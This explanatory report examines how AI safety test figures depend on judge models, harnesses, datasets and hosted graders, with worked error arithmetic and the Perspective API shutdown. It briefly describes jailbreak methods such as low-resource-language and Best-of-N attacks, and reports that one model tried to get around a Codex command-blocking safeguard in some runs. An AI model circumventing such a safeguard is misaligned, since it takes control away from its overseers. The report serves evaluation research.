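# How AI safety evidence depends on judge models, datasets and evaluation tools

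## What a safety test result depends on besides the model

Developers of AI models test them for harmful behaviour before release and usually publish the results as percentages, such as how often a model refused dangerous requests or how often an attacker got past its defences. Executives, auditors and regulators rely on these figures when deciding whether the model should be released to the public. Each figure depends on the test questions, the testing software, very often a second AI model that marks the answers, and a final calculation. A fault or change in any of these can make the figure meaningless, even if the model being tested hasn't changed.

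Suppose a company sells a chat assistant and claims that it helps with fewer than 2% of harmful requests. To support the claim, the company tested the assistant on 1,000 such requests and scored every response with a judge model, which is a language model or trained classifier that scores another model's outputs. The company rents this judge from another firm over the internet. The judge marked 11 responses as harmful help, so the company reported a rate of 1.1%. The usual 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 1,000 is about 0.55% to 1.96%, so the claim barely holds after allowing for sampling error. The interval also assumes that all 1,000 of the judge's verdicts are correct.

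### One request on its way to the percentage

Request number 417, for example, asks for a text message that pretends to be from a bank and gets people to hand over their card details. It is in the dataset, the fixed list of test items, because somebody decided that it counts as harmful.

The request then goes to the harness, the software that runs a test by sending prompts, parsing answers, applying limits and recording scores. This harness adds standing instructions that an ordinary user would never see, sends the request to the assistant, and cuts off any answer after 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On the way to the assistant, a safety classifier checks the request and lets it through. The classifier is a separate model in the deployed product that blocks or flags harmful inputs or outputs.

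The assistant replies that it cannot help with fraud, but then offers a sample message "for staff training" that would fool many people.

The harness now sends the request and the answer to the judge, along with written marking instructions. The judge returns a score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full harmful help), and this answer gets a 3. The company's analysis script counts only 4s and 5s as harmful, so request 417 is among the 989 counted as safe. The script then divides the 11 harmful answers by 1,000 and prints a rate of 1.1%.

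The evaluation pipeline is everything that turns a model into a reported result, and a short formula captures it:

R = A(J(H(M, D)))

The result of a safety test can be written as R = A(J(H(M, D))). The harness H runs the model M on the dataset D and collects the transcripts. The judge J turns the transcripts into scores, and the analysis A turns the scores into the result R. H also includes the limits, the computing environment, the safety classifier if the test includes it, and, where the model acts as an agent, the scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control loop that let it do so. The formula leaves out chance. Most models pick their words partly at random, so rerunning the same test can give a slightly different R.

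R can change even when M stays the same, as request 417 shows. The answer would count as harmful if the judge gave it a 4, or if the analyst counted scores of 3 and above as harmful. With a limit of 40 tokens, the judge might see only the polite refusal. An editor of the dataset might drop the request as ambiguous. None of these changes alters the assistant, but a small number of them could change the conclusion. If nine more responses counted as harmful, less than 1% of the 989 that passed, the total would reach 20, or 2.0%, and the claim of "fewer than 2%" would no longer be true.

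OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives a score of 0.934 for violent illicit behaviour, which means that roughly 6.6% of the responses broke the company's policy. OpenAI built the test set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 6.6% reflects the dataset as much as the model, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI also runs the test without system-level safeguards, so the score does not include the effect of the safety classifier. Language models grade the responses, as OpenAI stated in an earlier addendum to its GPT-5 system card.

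R can change even when M stays the same. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, measured safety was 4.8 percentage points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A script read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the free-form ones, so H and J both changed, and the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from each. Another of his checks isolates J better. If he had scored the same responses with a rule that looks for refusal phrases instead of the judge model, he would have invented, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

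A safety test result can depend on the harness, the program that runs the model as an agent. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, ran Qwen3.8-Max in two harnesses, Pi and OpenCode. The model was about equally capable in both, but the attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that count as successful, was substantially lower in Pi.

A different judge doesn't always change the conclusion, though. *HASTE* (2026), which presents a method for adapting agent software to new attacks, re-scored its final results with several judge models. The judges mostly agreed, and the method kept its lead over rival defences. A judge that is stricter with every defence can still rank them in the same order. But the assistant's claim depends on staying under a fixed 2% ceiling, so a uniformly stricter judge could overturn it.

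### What a safety case needs from the number

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and they have since spread to fields such as cars and healthcare. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the assistant, the objective is a rate of harmful help below 2%, and the scope is ordinary users' use of the present product with its present classifier. The evidence is the 1.1% test result, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) would class as empirical evidence, as distinct from other kinds such as expert judgement. The argument from the 1.1% to the objective has several steps.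 The judge's definition of harmful help has to match the company's. The 1,000 requests have to resemble what users will send. The harness has to let the assistant answer as it would in the product, and the product on sale today has to be the one that was tested. Most of these steps concern the pipeline, and a change in the pipeline can invalidate any of them.

### Three ways to lose a result

What becomes of the 1.1% depends on when things went wrong.

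Suppose the company ran its test in March. In June, after users complain about blocked homework questions, it loosens the safety classifier but doesn't change the model. The 1.1% figure still describes the March product correctly, but customers are now using the June product, which nobody has tested. The company would need to run a new test to get a figure for the current product. Developers do make such changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes continued monitoring after launch and further changes to the safeguards where appropriate.

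A component may also change between two tests. In September the company tests a new version of the assistant, gets 0.6%, and announces that it has nearly halved the rate. But the judge's owner has replaced the judge since the earlier test. Each figure may be accurate for the conditions of its own test, but the difference between them combines the effects of changing M and changing J, and no one can work out the size of each effect from the two figures alone. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets evolve.

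In a small example from the same card, OpenAI tested whether models respect a safeguard in Codex, its coding agent, that lets a second model block commands it rates as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and in 7.3% on what OpenAI calls a "slightly updated" version of the test. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The model, M, may also have changed, because OpenAI's comparison figures may come from later versions of a model.

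When an evaluation pipeline changes, it is better to re-evaluate older models with the new version. OpenAI recomputed earlier models' scores when it changed its implementation of HealthBench, a test of medical answers. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, re-estimated its results for older models when it revised its task suite in January 2026.

The worst case is a component that was faulty all along. If someone had mistyped the token limit as 50, the judge would have seen only the courteous opening of each answer, and the 1.1% would have been wrong on the day the company published it. OpenAI had a milder case with the Astra card, which came out on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench values to correct a misconfiguration in the test. After a discovery like that, someone has to rerun the test and review every decision that relied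 on the old figure.

When the company finds the mistyped limit, it loses its reason for believing that the assistant helps with fewer than 2% of harmful requests. The claim could still be true, since the actual rate could be 1% or 5%. The company should repeat the test with the right limit and a sound judge. If it then counts 40 harmful answers, it has evidence that the claim is false and should fix the assistant.

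The difference between an unsupported claim and a false one matters less than it seems when deciding whether to keep selling the product. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe, so neither kind of claim can justify a release. The rest of the safety case does matter. If human experts had also read a few hundred of the full answers and found almost no problems, the claim would still have some support without the judge's 1.1%.

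### Why nobody notices

When a safety test result changes but the tested model hasn't, the cause is often a component that another organization controls. For example, a company may use a judge model hosted by a provider that retrains it for all customers and has little reason to consider the effect on one customer's test. Similarly, the scores that Google's Perspective API, a hosted service for rating toxic language, gave to the same text shifted as Google retrained the underlying models.

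The judge's name also tends to stay the same. The company's script calls the judge by an alias, such as "latest", which the provider can point at a different version, so the script and its logs look identical in March and September. Published records don't help much. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 reported results and note that one model may appear as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 or OpenAI GPT-4. Of these names, only gpt-4-0613 identifies a dated version. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) or the maximum answer length.

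Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party, so there is usually no second score that might reveal a problem with the first. Even when two scores exist and disagree, the difference may not indicate a problem. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that organisations differ in their protocols, their judges and the number of attempts they allow an attacker.

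A judge that can no longer distinguish good from bad may go unnoticed, whereas a harness that crashes gets attention within minutes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of several language models score the same research proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave 93% of the proposals one and the same score. The output still looked normal, because all 252 replies that Zhang and Yang checked for format were readable and the new judge still wrote a specific justification for each proposal.

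Those were research proposals, not harmful requests, and Zhang and Yang found that the same new version could still distinguish between items in a set of code reviews. We therefore can't predict from this case how a given safety judge will behave. But a similar failure would be hard to notice in the assistant's test. If the rented judge began to score almost everything as harmless, the reported rate might fall from 1.1% to 0.2%, and the company would probably see the drop as an improvement.

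## Judge models: what changes when the grader is replaced

A judge model can wrongly pass an answer that a careful human reader would call harmful, or wrongly flag one that the reader would call harmless. How often it makes each mistake determines how far the reported rate of harmful answers is from the true rate. A replacement judge will nearly always have different error rates, so the reported rate will change too.

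### The judge-error formula

Let p be the true share of the assistant's answers that are harmful. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. On average, the judge will report

observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The term s·p comes from the harmful answers that the judge finds, and f·(1 − p) comes from its false alarms.

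Suppose that exactly 2% of the assistant's answers are harmful, or 20 in 1,000, so the claim of "fewer than 2%" is narrowly false. Two judges grade the same 1,000 answers. A strict judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.01 flags 18 of the 20 harmful answers and about 10 of the 980 harmless ones. The measured rate is 2.78%, so the claim fails. A lenient judge with s = 0.70 and f = 0.005 flags 14 of the harmful answers and about 5 of the harmless ones. The measured rate is 1.89%, so the claim passes. A cautious company might still hesitate to make the claim, because the 95% confidence interval for 19 flagged answers out of 1,000 reaches almost 3%.

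The lenient judge makes about 11 mistakes in 1,000 answers and the strict judge makes about 12, so a company that picked its judge by overall accuracy would pick the lenient one. Accuracy is a poor guide here because harmful answers are so rare that missing a third of them barely lowers it.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge's errors cancel out when the true rate is f / (f + 1 − s), where f is its false positive rate and s is its sensitivity. This rate is about 9.1% for the strict judge and 1.6% for the lenient one, so the strict judge overstates a true rate of 2% and the lenient judge understates it.

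If the company knows s and f, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Lee and colleagues take this correction from Rogan and Gladen (1978). It converts both 2.78% and 1.89% back to 2%. For the company's published 1.1%, the result depends heavily on the rented judge's error rates. The true rate is about 0.1% if they match the strict judge's and about 0.9% if they match the lenient judge's. If the rented judge never flags a harmless answer but catches only 30% of harmful ones, the true rate is 3.7% and the claim is false.

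To find out which case applies, the company has to compare the judge's verdicts with many human labels. Even if the judge flags none of 300 answers that humans labelled harmless, f could still be as high as about 1%, and false alarms at that rate would explain nearly all of the 1.1%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, with a much less accurate judge, about 200 labelled answers were enough to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points, but a claim with a 2% ceiling needs far more precision.

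A very low reported rate is not reassuring if the judge has low sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check AI transaction agents in production, found a sensitivity of roughly 0.2 and concluded that a near-zero reported rate gives no information about the true rate. The study covers transaction errors rather than harmful requests, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

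### The same answers under different judges

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) shows the effect of changing the judge by scoring the same answers from a model with extra safety training twice. GPT-4o-mini rated 100%, 100% and 98% of the answers harmless under three kinds of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same marking instructions, rated 96%, 95% and 93% harmless. The two judges agreed on 92% to 95% of individual answers, which the paper reasonably takes as support for its training method. But a disagreement of 5% to 8% is large compared with a 2% limit on harmful answers. The claim "fewer than 2% harmful" would hold for two of the three attacks under GPT-4o-mini and for none under Claude Sonnet 4.6. The disputed answers included refusals that still gave some information on the topic, much like request 417 with its sample message "for staff training".

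The gap can be far wider when the two graders use different methods. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) covers jailbreaks, or attempts to get a model past its safety training, including some that put the harmful request into a language with little training text. The average success rate of these low-resource-language attacks was 96.0% when a script searched the answers for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model graded them. Many answers probably contained neither the expected refusal phrases nor useful harmful content.

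A company can also replace its grader by rewriting the marking procedure and keeping the same judge model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published procedures on the same human-labelled answers. Five used the same judge model, and the sixth, HarmBench, used its own trained classifier. JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, came closest to the human labels. JailbreakBench, which asks for one overall verdict, agreed with the humans on 85.5% of the answers in one dataset, but the humans judged only 64.7% of the answers it flagged to be harmful.

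JADES had the lowest false positive rates, 5.8% on one dataset and 3.9% on the other. With f = 0.039, an assistant that never gave a harmful answer would still score 3.9% and fail the 2% test. But Mu's datasets consist of answers to jailbreaks, and one of them leaves out refusals. On the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary safety test, f should be much lower. So the company can't take f from a published comparison and would have to measure it on its own assistant's answers.

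### Three ways a new judge can differ

Many judges give a score on a scale instead of a yes or no, and a new version can change the scores in several ways. Zhang and Yang describe a judge by the equation

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessments of an item x on several criteria. In a safety test, the criteria might be how specific an answer is, how dangerous it is and how firmly it refuses. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, the offset b raises or lowers every total, and g converts the total into the printed score.

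If only b changes, the judge's scores all shift up or down by the same small amount, and the order of the answers stays the same. The answer to request 417 might rise from 3 to 4 and enter the count, along with other answers near the cut-off. The company can correct for this by converting old scores to new ones.

If w changes, the ranking of the answers changes. A judge that gives more weight to polite refusals would lower the score of request 417 and might raise that of a blunt but harmless answer. The number of flagged answers could stay at 11 even if the judge flags 11 different ones. Old scores can't be converted to new ones, because two answers with the same old score may need different new scores, so the company has to score every answer again.

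If g becomes flat, the judge loses resolution, giving the same score to answers of very different quality. Converting the scores does not help in this case, and Zhang and Yang advise against using the new judge.

They tested three replacements of openly available judges. They fixed each version by its file hash and kept the prompt and sampling settings constant so that only the judge changed. They also registered their analysis plans in advance. The judges scored a fixed set of 348 proposals from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness and identified flaws. The table gives the change in average score in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread, and the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed.

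| Replacement | Change in average score | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column allows for chance, since running the same version twice also changes the top 30%. By that measure, replacing the Gemma judge changed the ranking more than replacing the Mistral judge. Mistral's 59% is the most striking figure, but the new version accounts for only 14 points of it, because the old Mistral judge was already erratic.

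The new version of Qwen differed from the old mainly in being more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike. It also separated sound proposals from flawed ones better. But a linear conversion from old to new scores accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

The new version of Gemma graded weak proposals 0.80 SD more strictly and strong ones 0.43 SD more leniently than the old version did. These changes largely cancelled out in the average score, so a company that compared only averages would have concluded that little had changed.

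Mistral, the judge from the earlier example, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores no longer distinguished between most of them. Its written comments remained useful. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the scoring prompt restored part of the spread in scores, but changing the temperature did not. The fault therefore came from using this version of Mistral with this prompt, and examining either one alone would not have revealed it.

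Greater knowledge of the subject does not seem to explain why new versions of Qwen and Gemma score proposals differently from old ones. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of each model the same facts about each proposal, the gap in scores barely changed, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect as relevant ones.

The percentages don't apply to safety judges, because research proposals vary gradually in quality, whereas a safety test contains hundreds of plain refusals and a handful of harmful answers. Turnover in the top 30% is little help in predicting turnover in the worst 1%. Three replacements are also too few to estimate how often each failure occurs, but they do show that each of the three failures can happen with an ordinary update and that the average score can hide it.

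Zhang and Yang could identify the failures because they controlled everything else and had human ratings. A company that replaces its judge usually sees only that its score has moved. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases or fail on different items, or the software may have read its output differently. Software may have affected their own results in this way. When pairs of judges debated their verdicts, measured accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points, but the software recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict and kept no log of when this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore do not attribute the gain to the debate.

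### When the judge stays and the assistant changes

A judge's s and f depend on the answers it grades, so they can change even when the judge stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges on answers from four openly available models under five attack methods, using 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench judge's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct harmful requests and as high as 58% on Gemma-27B's. Results also varied by attack, and an attack that made one model's answers hard to judge did not necessarily do the same for another model's.

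The paper's title overstates the problem for ordinary tests. The researchers sent an answer to human labellers only if another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged it. This saved money, since most attacks fail and produce obvious refusals, but it also removed the answers that are easy to judge. The humans rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers as harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the two percentages), so most of the set are StrongREJECT's false alarms. The near-random accuracy applies to difficult answers like these and can't be used in the formula as the error rate for 1,000 ordinary requests. The variation between models is more useful for the assistant's case, because the researchers applied the same filter to every model.

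The human labels also depended on the cut-off. On a scale from 1 to 5, the researchers counted partial compliance (level 3) as harmful. The company counts only 4s and 5s, so they would probably disagree about request 417.

False alarms distort results most when an attacker can try repeatedly. Many tests count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its attempts. Suppose the model never gives a harmful answer and the judge has a false-alarm rate of f = 0.005. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. In 1,000 attempts it is over 99%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports inflated success rates of this kind for Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N ranked as the most successful attack until the researchers accounted for the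 judge's false alarms, after which it ranked as the least successful.

Style alone can change a judge's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories. A human annotator gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels. The HarmBench judge missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form but 36% when they were rewritten as stories, a rise of 0.24 in its false negative rate (1 − s). ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, while LLaMA Guard's changed little. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

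Such a shift could distort a safety claim. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, flagged 98% of the harmful ones (s = 0.98) and 12% of the harmless ones (f = 0.12). On the stories, s fell to 0.88 and f to 0.06. If 2% of an assistant's answers are harmful, the formula gives a reported rate of 13.7% for the original style and 7.6% for the storytelling style. A company could announce that it had nearly halved the rate of harmful help when it had only changed its assistant's tone. These error rates come from 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, so the two percentages are rough, and f would probably be lower on everyday refusals. Even so, WildGuard missed more harmful answers in the new style but would report a lower rate of harm, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms.

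Safety training often changes how a model apologises, and apologies strongly affect some judges' verdicts. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models on pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology. The right verdict was a tie, but most judges preferred the apologetic version, by as much as 98 percentage points. Command R tended to prefer the version without the apology. In more realistic comparisons between two different models' answers, adding an apology changed win rates by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the answers changed them by up to 30.

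These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and they chose the safer of two answers instead of scoring one answer at a time, so the effect may differ in size in the assistant's test. But request 417 has the structure that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant created artificially, a refusal followed by the harmful text. If the company trains its next version to open more answers with a refusal, the scores from an unchanged judge may improve even though human readers would see no improvement.

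A correction based on the old version's error rates may not fix this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, separately for two models answering the same exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. When Fiedler used a judge's error rates on one model to correct both models' results, one comparison came out in the wrong direction with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the judges were much more consistent between models. Exam answers are easier to mark than harmful answers, so a safety team has little reason to assume that its judge will have the same error rates on two versions of an assistant.

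### Would a newer or stronger judge solve the problem?

A better judge reduces the errors. Two of Zhang and Yang's three replacement judges separated sound proposals from flawed ones more clearly than the original did. Yang and colleagues also found that stronger judges were less affected by the order in which they saw two answers. Reversing the order changed 32% of the verdicts from their smallest judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and still changed 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7.

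A newer or larger judge model is not reliably more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. The only clear gain was between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up, on two of the datasets. None of the MiniMax releases was significantly more accurate than the one before, and no judge was best on every dataset.

A newer judge may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. In Zhang and Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that five updates to hosted judges changed their severity in essay scoring by different amounts and in different directions, even within one model family. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, larger judges generally agreed better with humans about safety but were not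 consistently more resistant to irrelevant features such as apologies.

Even a more accurate judge produces results that can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Replacing the lenient judge with a perfect one would raise the reported rate from 1.89% to 2%. The company should still switch, and have the new judge score the stored answers from the old test, which costs little.

### Would a panel of judges solve it?

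A panel works very well if its judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose three judges each have the strict judge's sensitivity (s = 0.90) and false positive rate (f = 0.01), and an answer counts as harmful when at least two of them flag it. The panel's sensitivity is 0.972 and its false positive rate is about 0.0003. If 2% of answers are actually harmful, the panel would report 1.97%, compared with 2.78% for a single judge. If all three judges make exactly the same mistakes, the panel also reports 2.78%, but uses three times as many judge calls.

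Real panels fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Even that much correlation makes the ten judges equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, according to the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. This matches the paper's own estimate. The most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, including judges from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that its nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes and found that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Asking one judge several times helps even less. In Yang and colleagues' tests, taking five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

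In safety tests, the judges can all be wrong together. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of harmful request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. Their average scores did not clearly match the human ratings either. The company therefore can't replace human checks with a unanimous panel. If it rents the judges from several providers, each provider can also change a component of the test.

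The most favourable evidence for panels comes from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who chose three judges partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions. The panel agreed well with human labels and was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges, although apologies and the order of the answers still had some effect. To choose such a panel, they first had to measure each judge's biases and compare its verdicts with human ones. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that judges share before deciding how to combine their votes. Zhang and Yang propose a similar check, of about 200 calls, before a single replacement judge scores anything that matters.

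## Hosted graders and models: silent updates, version pins and retirement

A company that rents its judge may not know that a replacement is coming, because the provider decides when to update the model or switch it off. The company then can't check the replacement before using it. The best-documented case is Perspective API, the toxicity-rating service mentioned earlier. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017, retrained it repeatedly without always telling users, and plans to close it at the end of 2026.

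### How updates to Perspective API changed published results

Perspective API gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service is free. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

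Many researchers have used Perspective API with RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset for testing whether language models produce toxic text. The dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each cut in two. A tester gives a language model the opening, called the prompt, and Perspective API scores the model's continuation. The dataset also includes Perspective API scores for the prompts, and labels any prompt that scores above 0.5 as toxic.

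In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API in February 2023 to rescore prompts it had scored before. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% drop (the paper gives 49%, which doesn't match its own counts). The texts were identical, so the whole change came from the grader. About 10,000 prompts changed from a toxic to a non-toxic rating, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

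Some of the changes were clear improvements. The score for the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The score for a sentence with a misspelt swear word rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Pozzobon and colleagues picked these examples because their scores had changed the most, so they don't prove that the typical change was an improvement.

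The updates also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, scored each language model when it was added and did not rescore it later, so its toxicity ranking mixed scores from several versions of Perspective API. In April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. On HELM's main toxicity metric, the share of continuations that count as toxic, 13 models got a different value and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place as its value fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its value stayed at 10.1%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so someone looking only for the safest few would have reached much the same answer.

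Research on reducing toxicity had a similar problem. UDDIA, a method for making a language model's output less toxic, was published only a few months before Pozzobon and colleagues' study. When they rescored the same outputs, its average worst-case score, which takes the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The UDDIA paper had copied the scores of competing methods from earlier work. If a grader becomes more lenient, scoring a new method today and copying older scores for its competitors gives the new method an unfair advantage. Subtracting a fixed amount from the older scores won't correct this, because the update changed some methods' scores more than others.

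### Why rescoring only the outputs isn't enough

Researchers usually report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts, because toxic prompts lead to more toxic continuations. In this test, Perspective API both sorts the prompts into these groups and grades the continuations.

If a researcher rescores the continuations but keeps the prompt labels from 2020, the "toxic" group still contains thousands of prompts like the one about arthropods, which the newer version scores as harmless. Models seldom continue such prompts with abuse, so including them lowers the group's average. The result combines the old definition of a toxic prompt with the new definition of a toxic continuation.

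The effect can be large. For one Anthropic model in HELM, Pozzobon and colleagues found that 9.5% of continuations of toxic prompts were toxic when they rescored only the continuations, and 14.0% when they also relabelled the prompts. For non-toxic prompts, the figure rose from 2.2% to 2.5%. No continuation's score changed between the two calculations. Both figures rose because the prompts relabelled as non-toxic had led to less toxicity than those left in the toxic group, but more than a typical non-toxic prompt.

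The assistant's test could go wrong in the same way. If the company used a rented classifier to choose the 1,000 harmful requests, it would have to sort the requests again and regrade the answers after an update.

### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw promises in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* to keep the service running until 31 December 2026, but offers no direct help with moving to another tool. The company says it is closing the service because there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues were still collecting scores from it on 28 August 2026, and they give the same closing date.

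After that, nobody can grade a new model's output with Perspective API, so researchers can't directly compare new models with the published results. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 tested Perspective API against other classifiers or human labels, and 18 criticised it.

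Using the same tool to filter training data and to grade the resulting model can also hide the tool's errors. Perspective API tends to overrate the toxicity of African American English, so a filter based on it removes much of that dialect from the training data. If Perspective API then grades the model, the test won't reveal this loss. Hartmann and colleagues argue that errors grow in this way across the field, but they didn't measure by how much.

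To preserve some of the record, they ran 77 datasets through the service between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and published scores for 5.9 million texts. Perspective API doesn't show which version produced a score, so they stored the time of each query instead. If Jigsaw updated the model during those three months, the archive mixes scores from different versions, and only the timestamps could help separate them. Researchers can use the archive to compare a successor with Perspective API on the same texts, but it can't supply a score for an answer a model writes in 2027.

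Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for a replacement, five technical and five about governance. On the technical side, every result should name a fixed version, and the documentation should state what the tool measures and where that measure stops applying. The tool should take context into account, return scores that reflect how much people agree, and come with separate accuracy figures for each language. On governance, it should be independent of any single company and of the models under test, be open about its weights and training data, give affected communities a say, undergo continuous outside audits, and have funding that would continue if one sponsor left.

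Most of these also apply to a judge of harmful requests. They are expensive, and Hartmann and colleagues neither estimated the cost nor tested a system against the list. They did compare existing tools with it and found none that both fixes its version and documents what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, offers its model under the alias omni-moderation-latest. Anyone can download Llama Guard's weights, but its users write their own definition of harm into the prompt and seldom keep track of versions of that prompt.

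### What an alias, a dated snapshot and a hash guarantee

A company can identify its judge in several ways, and they differ in how much they fix.

| Identifier | What it guarantees | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Alias, such as gemini-flash-latest | An answer from some model in the provider's range | The model itself, whenever the provider moves the alias |
| Dated snapshot, such as gpt-4-0613 | One version, as long as the provider keeps its word and still offers it | Serving software, hidden instructions, filters and availability |
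| Hash of the weight file | The exact weights, which anyone who has the file can check | Software, prompt and settings around the weights |

Providers often change the model behind an alias. Google switched gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, according to its changelog for the Gemini API, the service through which developers use its models (Google, 2026). A company that used this alias for grading in March and again in September used two different judges.

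A dated snapshot is much better, but the customer can't inspect the model behind the name and has to trust the provider. A company that holds the model file itself can check it without that trust by using a hash, a short code that a standard program computes from the file. Changing even one number in the weights will almost certainly produce a different hash. Zhang and Yang pinned their openly available judges this way. A hash doesn't give the same guarantee for a hosted model, because the hosting firm can publish the correct hash and still run another file on its servers.

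### Why a pinned model can still change

A version pin is a fixed identifier for one version of a component, such as a dated snapshot or a file hash. Pinning a hosted judge fixes at most the model's weights, but the verdict also depends on the rest of the provider's system.

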